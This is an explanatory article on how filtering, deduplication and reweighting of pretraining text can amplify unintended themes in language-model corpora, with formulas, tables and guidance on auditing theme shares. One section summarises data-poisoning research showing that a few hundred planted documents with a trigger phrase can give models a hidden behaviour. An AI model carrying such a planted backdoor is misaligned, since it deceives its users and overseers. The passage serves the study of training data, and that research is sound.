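# How filtering and reweighting pretraining data can amplify unintended themes

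## How pretraining text is filtered and reweighted

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text called the pretraining corpus. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Most of the pretraining corpus comes from the public web, but developers discard most web text and repeat some of what remains. Both steps change the make-up of the corpus, including the proportions of subjects and attitudes that developers did not intend to change.

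Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole common words and otherwise pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and lowers the average penalty over all tokens.

Minimizing that average pushes the model to match the proportions of its corpus. Suppose "she" follows the words "The nurse said that" in 80% of cases and "he" in 20%. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2. If a filter deletes half of the documents with "she", the best prediction for "he" rises from 0.2 to 0.33, even though the documents with "he" have not changed. Repetition also changes the proportions, since a document that appears seven times counts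 seven times in the average.

However, the model learns how often each continuation follows a given context, so deleting a million recipes hardly affects what it predicts after "The nurse said that". A theme's share of the whole corpus therefore matters most where the preceding text leaves the subject or tone open.

### From crawl to corpus

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the best-documented pipelines (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. Software first stripped the page code and kept the text.

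A small classifier usually detects language by scoring each page. Olmo 3 kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, which removed 2.4% of the original pool. This share is small partly because the classifier ran late, on pages that earlier rules had kept. For other languages, this step can account for most of the pages removed. In *ChineseWebText* (2023), the preparation stage, which selects Chinese pages, kept about 4.65% of the original crawl.

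Heuristic rules, which are simple tests of a document's form and not its meaning, account for most of the early removals. In Olmo 3, length limits removed 40% of the original documents, tests for too many symbols or too few letters removed 22%, and a test for internal repetition removed 12.5%. After all the rules and the language filter, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the starting number.

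Deduplication then cut that to 9.7 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of the surviving documents, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest. A third pass deleted repeated passages inside documents, about 14% of the remaining text. Developers deduplicate to save computation and to keep the model from memorising passages word for word, but doing so also reweights the corpus. A press release on a thousand websites starts with a thousand times the weight of a page that nobody copied, and after deduplication the two have equal weight.

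Blocklists and toxicity filters target content. The simplest kind bans web addresses, and developers often run it first because it takes little compute. In Olmo 3 it removed 0.9% of documents. Word lists can remove more; the sensitive-word step in *ChineseWebText* removed 11% of the text that reached it. Other developers use trained classifiers. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, uses a language model to score each page for toxicity and educational value. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how filtering methods could serve censors, keyword and address rules are better suited to deleting specific facts or events, while trained classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints.

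Classifiers also miss some of the pages they are meant to identify. Olmo 3's topic classifier, which sorts pages without deleting them, was correct for 89% of the pages it labelled "Adult Content" in a test sample, but it identified only 57.5% of the pages that belonged in that category. A filter that missed the same share would leave more than two fifths of its target pages in the corpus, and those would not be a random sample of all the pages it targeted.

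Quality classifiers come next, and their strictness varies widely. A developer picks examples of good text, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and uses it to score all other text by how closely it resembles the examples. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mainly chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so the classifier gives high scores to text that resembles a helpful explanation. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a light classifier that removes about 3% of English text. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers removed roughly 75% of their web data, keeping only pages above a threshold for educational value. The quality step in *ChineseWebText* removed 58%.

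For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 quality tiers. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-quality 40% and repeated better text more often, with up to seven copies of the best.

Domain mixing sets how much of each topic and source goes into training. To find good proportions, the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and measured how well each predicted the answers to benchmark questions. They then fitted a statistical model to the results and solved for the mix with the lowest predicted error, with a cap on repetition. For web text the winning mix strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. Across all sources, the team turned a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens into a training mix of 5.9 trillion:

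| Source | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
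| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

This search optimized only for benchmark error, so a change in how the corpus portrays nurses or robots, for example, would have influenced it only by affecting a benchmark.

Many developers do not choose topic proportions. *CORTEX* (2026) compares four well-known web pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and finds that all of them deduplicate but none sorts documents by domain. *OPEN-1B* weights each source in proportion to its size on disk after other teams' filters have shrunk it. In such cases, the filters determine the proportions of the corpus, producing an implicit mixture.

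Midtraining is a short extra stage at the end of pretraining that uses a small, heavily curated set of text. For Olmo 3, it ran for 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the length of the main run. About a fifth of those tokens were synthetic mathematics, and another fifth were code. Question-and-answer text made up 14%, and worked reasoning and instructions together made up another 14%. Ordinary web pages and PDFs fell from nearly 90% of the main mix to about a third of the midtraining mix. A kind of text too scarce to matter among trillions of tokens can therefore be prominent in the last stretch before post-training.

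### Why developers filter

Developers most often filter and reweight text to get better performance from a given budget. In one test on models with one billion parameters, the Olmo 3 team found that repeating better text more often beat every simple cut-off it tried. On mathematics questions, this method scored 0.740 bits per byte, against 0.843 for the best cut-off. The score is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering matters less as computing power grows, so the advantage may not last. However, its experiments leave out reweighting and post-training, and filtering should still help where computing power is the bottleneck.

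The other main reason for filtering is safety. Toxicity filters are meant to stop models from producing abuse, but *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), reports studies finding that they marginalized minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. More recently, developers have begun to remove text that could help someone build a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this approach as promising but sensitive to how developers carry it out. One multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. The same paper lists as an open problem whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on a model's abilities in another.

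The newest reason for filtering is how AI is portrayed. Much writing about AI, especially fiction, describes systems that deceive or turn on people, and some researchers remove it in the hope that models will not imitate those systems.

### How little developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, which they found mainly through public leaderboards. They looked for any method of keeping harmful content out of pretraining data and sorted what they found into eight types:

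- using only authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia and books;
- seeding, which means collecting pages by some outside signal, such as links that Reddit users voted up;
- quality classifiers;
- toxicity classifiers;
- rules, mostly lists of banned words;
- lists of banned web addresses;
- human involvement, for example communities that nominate websites to crawl;
- an internal safety policy, which the developer mentions without showing how it works.

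The first two types select text rather than remove it, and quality classifiers are not designed to detect harm. The survey includes authoritative sources because using them was a standard approach before the wave of research on the ethics of language models. Ten entries in its table, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, fit none of the eight types because their reports describe no filter for harm.

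Stranisci and Hardmeier also trace a decline in openness. Early models such as BERT used no filter for harmful content. Developers of the second generation published their methods and data, so outsiders could examine C4, a web corpus from 2020, before and after filtering. Most later reports follow the standard documentation templates but describe the filtering only in general terms, and few developers release the scripts. The survey may underrepresent small open projects, which tend to disclose more, because leaderboards favour prominent models.

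Reports from 2026 also give little detail about filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages but describes filtering in a single phrase: "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions the removal of certain personal and other sensitive data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is slightly more specific, naming sexual content and personal data as targets. None of these passages gives the amount of data removed.

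The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, but they can complete it without revealing how much text a quality filter discarded. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the template's section on data processing covers two matters, copyright holders' reservations and the removal of illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and attributes the removal of illegal content to "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The company entered "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about processing.

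Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Small open projects such as Pleias and Apertus received the highest grades. The summary for Claude Opus 5 received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how filtering changed the corpora of the most widely used models. They have to work with open corpora, or rebuild the filters and run them on fresh web pages.

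### The worry, and three questions to keep apart

A hypothetical library has 1,000 books, including 30 picture books about friendly sharks and 10 thrillers in which sharks eat swimmers. If the librarian removes 500 books on other subjects, shark books rise from 4% to 8% of the collection without the library adding any. If the 500 removed books instead include all the shark picture books, shark books fall to 2% of the collection, but all of them are thrillers, whose share has doubled from 1% to 2%.

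Filtering pretraining data for one kind of content can make another kind more prominent. It can also remove the kinder portrayals of a subject, such as a group of people, a disease or AI systems, while leaving the less kind ones in place.

Besides a theme's share of the data, its absolute exposure matters, meaning how many tokens about the theme the model trains on. A child who reads the whole reduced library in the first case still reads 40 shark books. That number rises only if the librarian fills the empty shelves with second copies. In real corpora, the two measures can move in opposite directions. Academic PDFs rose from 10.4% of Olmo 3's pool to 13.6% of its training mix, while their token count fell from 972 billion to 805 billion. Code rose on both measures because the team repeated it.

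The third question is whether the model behaves differently. Measuring the theme's share of the data and the model's exposure to it does not settle this, because the extra text may affect only contexts where the theme was already being discussed, and post-training may hide what the model learned. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in the text in question and compare their behavior. That is expensive, and much of the evidence on filtering consists of document and word counts, which measure only share and exposure.

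## The arithmetic of removing text

A theme's share after filtering depends on how much of the theme the filter removes and how much of the whole corpus it removes. Suppose a corpus holds *N* tokens and a theme makes up a share *p* of them. If the filter's removal rate for the theme is *r*, then *Np*(1 − *r*) of the theme's tokens survive. If the filter discards a fraction *R* of the whole corpus, *N*(1 − *R*) tokens survive in total. Dividing the theme's surviving tokens by that total gives its new share:

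new share = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *R*)

The size of the corpus cancels out, so the formula holds for a small sample as well as for the whole web. It also works with documents in place of tokens if every quantity uses the same unit. The two units can give different answers, because a filter that mostly discards long documents removes a larger fraction of the tokens than of the documents.

Dividing the new share by the old one gives the amplification factor, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *R*). It exceeds 1 whenever *r* is smaller than *R*, so a theme gains share when the filter removes a smaller fraction of it than of the whole corpus. For example, if a filter discards half of a corpus but only a fifth of its medical pages, the share of medical pages rises by 60%, even though there are fewer of them.

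### A ceiling on growth

The amplification factor is largest when the filter leaves a theme untouched. Then *r* is zero and the factor is 1/(1 − *R*), so no theme can grow by more than that:

| Fraction of corpus removed | Largest possible amplification factor | Highest new share for a theme that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| 9.3% | 1.10 | 1.10% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
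| 90% | 10 | 10% |

The 9.3% row matches the cut Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made in *Alignment Pretraining* when they removed writing about AI from a corpus. Light filters can barely raise a theme's share of the whole corpus. Olmo 3's list of banned web addresses removed 0.9% of documents, so it could not have raised any theme's share by even 1% of its original value. The educational-value threshold in *OPEN-1B* discarded roughly 75% of the web data, which could have made a theme's share four times as large.

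Each filter can raise a theme's share of the data by at most a certain factor, and when several filters run in sequence, these maximum factors multiply. Olmo 3's pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents and had 9.7 billion left after deduplication. A kind of page that lost no documents at any step would have ended up with 26 times its original share of documents.

The limit on how much a theme can grow does not apply to how much it can shrink. A filter that removes 1% of a corpus can eliminate a theme that made up exactly that 1%, but the gain is spread across the remaining text, so every other theme grows by only about 1% relative to its previous share. A light filter can therefore shrink a small theme by a far larger proportion than it can enlarge any other.

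### Shares inside a narrow subject

The ceiling for the whole corpus is a poor guide to a single subject, because what a model writes about nurses, for example, depends mainly on the documents that mention them. The same formula applies within a subject, with *R* as the fraction of that subject's documents that the filter removes. A filter that discards a thousandth of a corpus may discard nine tenths of the documents on one subject, which raises the ceiling for that subject to 10.

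As an invented example, take 1,000 documents about AI. A filter meant to remove all of them catches 95% of the news and 95% of the writing on AI safety, but only half of the fiction about hostile machines:

| Kind of document | Before | Removal rate | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 600 | 95% | 30 | 60% | 32% |
| Safety writing | 300 | 95% | 15 | 30% | 16% |
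| Hostile fiction | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 53% |
| All AI documents | 1,000 | 90.5% | 95 | 100% | 100% |

The filter removes half of the stories, but fiction's share of the documents about AI rises from 10% to about 53%. If the 1,000 documents belonged to a corpus of one million, hostile fiction's share of the whole corpus would still fall, from 0.01% to about 0.005%.

For example, a blocklist of technical terms would catch most news reports and research papers about AI, but it could miss a short story that refers to its AI only by name.

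Tightening such a filter can make the imbalance worse. If the developer raises the removal rate for news and safety writing from 95% to 99% and the rate for fiction stays at 50%, nine non-fiction documents and 50 stories survive, so fiction makes up 85% of what remains. The imbalance would not arise if the filter removed every kind of AI document at the same rate, however high.

### Three routes to amplification

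Renormalisation, the rise in a theme's share when a filter removes other text, is the simplest form of amplification. It doubled the share of shark books in the library, and it happens even when the filter makes no mistakes. It raises the shares of all untouched themes by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay the same.

A filter changes those proportions if it makes more mistakes on one portrayal of a subject than on another. OpenAI gives a toy example of an image filter that removes 75% of dog photos and 50% of cat photos, turning an even split into two-thirds cats. This can happen even when *R* is small, because a filter can badly distort the balance within a small subject while removing very little of the corpus.

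If filtering leaves too little text for the planned training run, a developer may fill the gap by repeating text that passed the filter. Repeating all of it evenly does not change each theme's share of the data any further, but the model trains on more text containing every surviving theme. If the extra copies come mainly from favoured sources, the shares change again.

Whether a model's exposure to a theme rises depends on what the developer does after filtering. In the next table, a theme initially makes up 1 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token corpus, and a filter removes half of the corpus but none of the theme's tokens.

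| After filtering, the developer | Total training tokens | Theme's training tokens | Theme's share | Theme's distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trains on the smaller corpus | 50 billion | 1 billion | 2% | 1 billion |
| repeats the kept text once | 100 billion | 2 billion | 2% | 1 billion |
| adds new text of the same kind that passed the filter | 100 billion | 2 billion | 2% | 2 billion |
| adds text that never mentions the theme | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | 1 billion |

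Without refill, filtering multiplies a theme's exposure by 1 − *r*, which cannot exceed 1, so the theme's share can rise but its exposure cannot. With a fixed token budget and a refill that resembles the kept text, exposure changes by the same factor as share, (1 − *r*)/(1 − *R*). For example, Tice and colleagues resampled the documents they had kept to extend their filtered corpus from 453.5 billion unique tokens to 500 billion, so exposure to an untouched theme rose by about 10%.

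Many developers replace the text they filter out without repeating any documents. If the available pool is three times as large as the training budget, discarding half of the pool still leaves enough text for the whole run. The developer draws a larger fraction of what remains, so the themes that remain after filtering appear in more new documents.

In the AI example, the filter removed 905 documents from a corpus of one million, so refilling the corpus would increase exposure to the 50 surviving stories by only about 0.1%. Exposure to the fiction would stay at roughly half its original level, even though the surviving stories would make up most of the remaining documents about AI.

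Deliberate upsampling can raise exposure much further. The number of passes over a domain equals the number of tokens drawn from it during training divided by the number it contains. For the code in Olmo 3's mix, this is about three passes. Methods that search for good mixtures often cap this number. As *LinMix* (2026) explains, if no domain may exceed κ times its natural share, no domain gets more than κ × (training budget ÷ total pool) passes. With a cap of 4 and a budget half the size of the pool, the limit is two passes.

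### Whether share or count matters more

Diluting examples of a pattern with other text should do little to stop a model from learning it if the model needs only a certain number of examples, but should matter a great deal if learning depends on their share of the training text. The clearest evidence that a small number of examples can be enough comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to give the model a hidden behaviour.

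Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They added the same few hundred documents to each corpus to teach a hidden behaviour. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but models of every size learned the behaviour.

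Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of dilution. To check whether the amount of ordinary text mattered by itself, the team trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount and got similar results. They also varied the share of planted text fiftyfold in a partly trained model, and success still depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had seen.

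This result fits the arithmetic of narrow subjects. The planted behaviour appears only after a particular trigger phrase, which ordinary text does not contain. Adding clean documents lowers the planted documents' share of the corpus, but their share of the text containing the phrase stays at or near 100%. Because the clean text lacks the phrase, it does not teach the model a different continuation.

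Most themes have competing text in the corpus. A corpus with hostile writing about a religious group will usually also contain neutral and friendly writing about it, so the poisoning result from Souly and colleagues does not show that a few hundred hostile documents would set a model's attitude. They studied only a narrow set of behaviours and did not test whether behaviours planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the behaviours.

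When two continuations compete, the ratio of their counts matters. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of count from that of ratio by pretraining BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on versions of Wikipedia with altered frequencies of certain verb forms. They then tested whether BERT chose the correct verb form, singular or plural, for each sentence.

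In nonsense sentences, where only the grammar could guide the choice, BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the correct form had been at least 16 times as common in training as the incorrect one, and 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form had been at least 16 times as common. These figures alone cannot separate the effect of a form's count from the effect of its ratio to the other form, because common words tend to have both high counts and favourable ratios. Training on the altered datasets showed that count and ratio each had an effect.

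Count and ratio also caused different kinds of error. When a verb form was rare, BERT often had not learned whether it was singular or plural. When one form of a verb was much more common than the other, BERT tended to choose the common form even where the grammar required the other. This suggests that count matters more for whether a model learns something, and ratio for which of several learned options it prefers.

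Later experiments on factual claims also found that the ratio matters. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes models that were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) on text in which two kinds of source contradicted each other. When equal amounts of other text supported each source, the models preferred them about equally. As the amounts became more unequal, the models increasingly favoured the source with more support.

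*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) repeatedly restarted training from the same saved model and changed only how often the text linked each of two rival answers to a keyword. The model's preference moved towards the more frequent answer in all nine combinations of model and random seed. The effect was about ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama, so the direction of such a shift is easier to predict than its size.

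A high number of exposures is not always enough either. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that when invented biographies made up less than a threshold share of the training data, a small model memorised almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each.

Developers can also make text more influential without showing the model more of it. Training adjusts the model in proportion to the penalties it receives, so doubling the penalty on a document has an effect similar to showing it twice. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) tests this by fixing the ratio of two kinds of text at 7 to 1 or 3 to 1 and changing only how much weight each gets. At both ratios, doubling the relative weight of the rarer kind improved scores on both general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. An audit that counts documents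 would miss such a change.

### What repeated text is worth

After a refill, a theme's token count overstates how much new material the model has seen. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that a few passes over the same text cost almost nothing compared with fresh text, after which the value of repetition decays. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that decay more directly. They trained a model several times over on *U* unique tokens, for *D* training tokens in total. They then worked out how many fresh tokens, *U*ₑ, would have produced the same prediction error in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is:

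value = (*U*ₑ − *U*) / (*D* − *U*)

A value of 1 means repeated text was as useful as fresh text, and 0 means it was useless. In the main experiment, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to 0.5 after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

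If a filter removes half of a corpus and the developer repeats the rest once, the model makes two passes over the remaining text, and the second is worth nearly as much as fresh text. If a filter removes 90%, restoring the corpus to its old size takes ten passes. The model then trains on ten times as many tokens of any theme the filter left untouched, but the repeats are worth at most half as much as fresh text, and considerably less in shorter training runs.

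Developers more often repeat part of a corpus than all of it. Chai and Xiong also tested this case, drawing half of the training tokens from a repeated subset and half from fresh text. Showing the subset twice raised prediction error by at most 0.004 bits per byte, and showing it eight times raised it by 0.022 to 0.034. Replaying the same block many times in a row was far more harmful than returning to it once per pass.

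The effect of repeated text depends on how many different documents it contains, even when its share of the training tokens is fixed. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reported that repeating a small fraction of the data at the wrong frequency can severely degrade a model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of training tokens to repeated documents in every run and varied only the number of repeats.

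Repetition did the most harm to a model with 344 million parameters when a pool of about 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. The model then predicted new text no better than one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. Showing a larger pool fewer times, or a tiny pool many more times, generally did less harm. Two themes that each make up 10% of a corpus can therefore affect training quite differently if one consists of many documents and the other of a few documents copied many times.

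The length of the training run matters for the same reason. If a source of *n* tokens has share *h* in a run of *T* tokens, the model passes over it *Th*/*n* times, so the same share means more repetition in a longer run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text and looked for the best proportions. For their largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text differed by 85 percentage points between a short test run and a run about 16 times as long. When they shrank the sources along with the test run, so that the number of passes matched, the gap fell to 10 points.

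All of these studies measured how well models predicted unseen text, mostly using models far smaller than commercial ones. None measured whether a repeated theme becomes more prominent in what a model writes. Repeated text could lose most of its value for general prediction and still strongly affect a model's writing, since models tend to memorise passages they see many times.

### Why shares cannot move independently

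Shares that must add up to 100% are an example of compositional data, which statisticians have studied for decades. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, use tigers and ladybugs to illustrate the difficulty. In an open field, adding ladybugs does not change the number of tigers. If the field instead has a fixed number of slots, all full, each new ladybug must displace a tiger or another ladybug. DNA sequencing machines have a fixed capacity like this, and so does a training run with a fixed token budget.

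In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) compare choosing a data mixture to varying a recipe, where more of one ingredient means a smaller proportion of the others. If a training run with more code gives a different result, the cause could be the added code or the smaller share of other data. Mao and Du reanalysed 512 small training runs on mixtures of 17 domains and found that several domains that looked weak by themselves were useful in combination with others, especially with web text.

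The shares of two themes can also appear related when nothing connects the themes. *Proportionality*, a paper on data from molecular biology, cites the statistician Karl Pearson's observation that dividing two unrelated quantities by a third makes the results correlate. In filtered corpora, 1 − *R* can be the common divisor. Suppose a researcher compares ten filters of different strictness, none of which removes recipes or football reports. Both themes will have higher shares under the stricter filters, and their shares will be perfectly correlated.

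Ratios between themes avoid this problem. For two themes with removal rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, filtering multiplies the ratio of their shares by (1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₂). The fraction *R* cancels, so renormalisation alone leaves the ratio unchanged. In the AI example, the shares of news and safety writing both fall by nearly half, but their ratio stays at 2:1 because the filter removed them at the same rate. The ratio of fiction to news rises tenfold, from 1:6 to 5:3, because the filter's errors were uneven.

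Researchers usually take the logarithm of such ratios, so that a doubling and a halving count as changes of equal size in opposite directions. To compare many themes at once, they often use the centred log-ratio, log(*x*ᵢ/*G*), where *x*ᵢ is the share of theme *i* and *G* is the geometric mean of all the shares. If a filter removes a theme completely, they have to substitute a small value for its share, because zero has no logarithm.

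Statisticians disagree about when ratios are necessary. Gloor and colleagues recommend them at every stage of analysing sequencing data. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that the case for ratios depends on the data being incomplete. If a study measures only some of the parts, adding another part changes every share but none of the ratios between the original parts. When the parts cover everything, as activities do in a 24-hour day, shares are valid and often easier to interpret. A fall in one part as another rises is then a real trade-off.

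By that standard, plain shares suit a corpus that a developer has sorted completely into non-overlapping topics, as the Olmo 3 team did with its web text. If an audit tracks only a few themes, such as mentions of particular religions, and calculates shares among those themes alone, ratios are safer because adding another religion to the list would change every percentage.

Shares and ratios do not show how much text a filter removed, so an auditor also needs the size of the corpus before and after filtering. Rearranging the original formula shows that the fraction of a theme's text that survives equals its amplification factor multiplied by 1 − *R*, the fraction of the whole corpus that survives. If a theme's share doubled in a corpus that lost 75% of its text, the filter removed half of the theme's text. If the developer publishes only the theme's shares, an auditor cannot rule out that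 the filter removed half of the corpus and none of the theme.

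## How a shift in themes is measured

To calculate an amplification factor, an auditor must know which documents contain the theme. Nobody can read billions of documents, so audits rely on automatic detectors, whose mistakes can look like effects of the filter. Some methods count a theme the auditor chose in advance. Others compare two sets of text and report whatever differs most, which can reveal shifts nobody thought to look for.

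### Counting words

The simplest detector is a list of keywords. It needs little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. Tools such as What's In My Big Data, released in 2023, let researchers count and search for phrases across large open corpora.

An auditor can also compare the frequency of every word in the vocabulary. It is best to compare the text the filter kept with the text it removed, because the corpora before and after filtering share most of their documents. If a word occurs *a* times among *A* kept words and *b* times among *B* removed words, its log-odds ratio is:

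log [ (*a* / (*A* − *a*)) / (*b* / (*B* − *b*)) ]

The standard error of the log ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the word's counts in the kept and removed text. For a word that occurs 400 times in a million kept words and 300 times in a million removed words, the natural log of the ratio is 0.29 and the standard error is 0.076. The log ratio is therefore 3.8 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rare words often produce extreme ratios by chance, so auditors dampen these ratios by adding a small count to each word in proportion to its frequency in some background text.

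This standard error treats every occurrence as independent, but one fan page can contain "robot" 200 times. Counting documents instead of occurrences avoids the problem, as does repeatedly resampling whole documents to see how much the result varies. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 such resamplings to measure how closely different harm filters agreed.

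Keyword counts are inaccurate when a word has several meanings or a document discusses the theme in other words. They are most misleading when the filter is a blocklist and the auditor searches for the same words. The theme then seems to have vanished, although every document that discusses it without those words is still in the data.

Longer search phrases are more specific but more likely to miss copies of a passage. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counted exact copies of passages from novels in the training corpus of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Most counts held steady as the searched passage grew from 6 to 40 words, but a few fell sharply beyond 25 words, and one reached zero by 10. Small differences between editions or in text extraction could cause such drops.

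### Topic classifiers and clusters

A topic classifier categorizes each page using the whole page. To build one, a developer defines a set of categories, has a large language model label a sample of pages, and trains a much smaller model to predict those labels. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) did this for 24 topics and 24 formats. The developer can then run the small model on the whole corpus before and after filtering to measure each category's share.

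The same classifier has to label both datasets being compared. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that Romanian web text contains less science and more finance and cooking than English web text. However, it used a different classifier for each language, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers.

Clustering can group documents without predefined categories. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar lists, and an algorithm such as k-means uses the lists to divide the documents into groups. The auditor should form the groups once, on the unfiltered text, and then count how many documents each group loses. Someone still has to work out what the documents in each group have in common, and the groups may not follow the distinction that matters. Wettig and colleagues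 found that their clusters matched topics far better than formats, so such clusters could easily miss a shift from news reports to short stories on the same subject.

Embeddings can also show what a filter responds to. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) grouped documents by the score a quality classifier gave them and compared the groups' average embeddings. It found that these classifiers can respond to features unrelated to quality, and in one case the scores depended on document length.

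### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Suppose a fraction *p* of documents carry a theme. A detector flags some of these correctly (its true positive rate, TPR) and also flags some of the other documents (its false positive rate, FPR). The fraction it flags in total is:

*q* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR

An auditor who knows both rates can solve for the true prevalence:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

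For rare themes, even a tiny false positive rate can swamp the signal. The next table assumes a theme in 1 of 10,000 documents and a detector that finds 90% of them:

| False positive rate | Documents flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct | Rise in flags if the theme grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 0.8% |
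| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 0.09% |

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a 10% rise in the theme looks like a rise of less than 1%. The correction formula can recover the true figure only if the auditor knows the false positive rate very precisely, because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

It is often easier to check a sample of the flagged documents by hand and estimate what share of the flags are correct. The true prevalence equals the flagged fraction multiplied by that share, divided by the true positive rate. For example, 89% of the adult-content labels from Olmo 3's topic classifier are correct, and the classifier finds 57.5% of such pages. If it labelled 1% of a corpus as adult content, the true share would be about 1.5%, provided the test pages resembled the corpus.

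A detector's true and false positive rates can both change when the text does. If a filter removes the most blatant examples of hate speech, the remaining ones are harder to recognise, and the detector's true positive rate falls. The auditor would then overestimate how much the filter removed. If the false positive rate in the table's fourth row rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, flags would increase by 9% even if the theme were no more common. An auditor should therefore measure both rates separately on kept and removed documents.

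### How many documents an audit needs

Even a perfect detector needs very large samples to find a small change in a rare theme. Suppose an auditor draws independent random samples before and after filtering and wants to detect a relative change of *δ*. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Each sample then needs about this many documents:

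*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *δ*²)

For a 10% rise in a theme found in 1 of 10,000 documents, *n* is about 15.7 million documents per sample. The first sample would contain about 1,570 documents on the theme and the second about 1,727. The difference of 157 has to be distinguished from random variation with a standard deviation of about 56. With a detector that has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, each sample would need about 37 million documents.

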